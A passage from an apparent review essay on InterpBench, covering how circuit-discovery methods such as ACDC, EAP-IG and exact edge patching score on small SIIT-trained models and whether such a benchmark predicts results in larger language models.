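These scores use KL divergence as the metric. With a metric specific to each task, EAP scores slightly higher on comparing years, 0.89 to 0.87. The hand-made references have the faults described earlier. The scores also depend a good deal on the set-up, since Conmy and colleagues reported 0.869 for ACDC on IOI.

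The near-tie between ACDC and EAP-IG on InterpBench doesn't seem to hold in larger models, where *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found ACDC's circuits far more accurate than EAP-IG's. A practitioner who relied on the 2024 InterpBench result could therefore choose badly. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for this kind of work, recommends EAP-IG as the default. That is reasonable on the grounds that EAP-IG needs less computation, but the near-tie is not a good argument for using it in larger models.

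MIB tested EAP on both an SIIT model and ordinary models. On the SIIT model, EAP did better with mean ablation (0.78) than with interchange interventions (0.73). On the ordinary models, MIB measured how closely the circuits matched the full model's behaviour, and EAP did better with interchange interventions on all 11 combinations of model and task. Those behavioural tests also used interchange interventions, which favours a method that estimates their effects, so the reversal may come from the measure rather than the models.

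Exact edge patching's ranking changed even more. On the IOI task in GPT-2, it scored 2.30 on MIB's measure of how well circuits perform the task, higher than every other baseline Arad and colleagues list. EAP with interchange interventions scored 1.20. A method scores higher on that measure if it ranks helpful edges first and harmful ones last. The SIIT labels don't distinguish helpful edges from harmful ones, so both results can be correct.

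### Is the benchmark worth having?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and that each performs only one task. They defend the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that can't find accurate circuits in these models won't give faithful results in the largest language models.

It would be more natural to call this a best case, since the networks are tiny and the circuits simple. The argument works if everything that makes a method fail on InterpBench also exists in larger models. That is plausible when a method can't handle redundancy or several components writing to the same stream. The argument fails when the obstacle comes from the benchmark itself, such as unusually small gradients or wrong labels. The two results for exact edge patching show how misleading a low score could be. A high score doesn't guarantee that a method will work in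 larger models either, as EAP-IG's results there suggest.

The researcher Zach Furman argued that interpretability has no equivalent of the public tests that quickly expose bad ideas elsewhere in machine learning. He cited a study that applied standard neuroscience tools to a simple microprocessor and produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works. Furman discussed this difficulty online with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who proposed the idea for InterpBench.

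Garriga-Alonso asked why the field shouldn't require tests on systems whose workings are known, as in that study. Such tests would reduce all the sources of doubt to the single problem of making the test systems realistic enough. He said this was the idea behind InterpBench and that, with better execution, it could still lead to progress.

Furman agreed that the direction was good but saw a dilemma. Researchers can't be sure that a realistically trained model learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force an algorithm into it, the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic. He didn't think this was unsolvable, but he thought nobody should try to raise a score on InterpBench as they would on MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models.

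The evidence supports Furman's caution. SIIT was meant to escape the dilemma by combining a known algorithm with ordinary training. It partly succeeds, but it leaves some doubt about both. A surprising score may come from the method, the labels or a quirk of the training, and finding out which takes further experiments. Those experiments are at least possible on networks this small, and Garriga-Alonso's hope for better execution seems reasonable to that extent.

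Gupta has become much more pessimistic. Asking whether the work was useful, he answers "Not really. Things don't scale." He cites the long development time, the growing number of interventions, and the need to artificially add properties such as superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions) between components. He also thinks circuit discovery based on activations is "doomed" now that the systems of interest are reasoning models and large clusters of agents.

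His point about scaling is strong for SIIT, because nobody has published an SIIT model anywhere near the size of a modern language model. But his verdict that the work was "completely useless" goes too far. Geng and colleagues needed circuits known in advance to show that a faithfulness score can rate a much worse circuit above the planted one, and they got those circuits from InterpBench.
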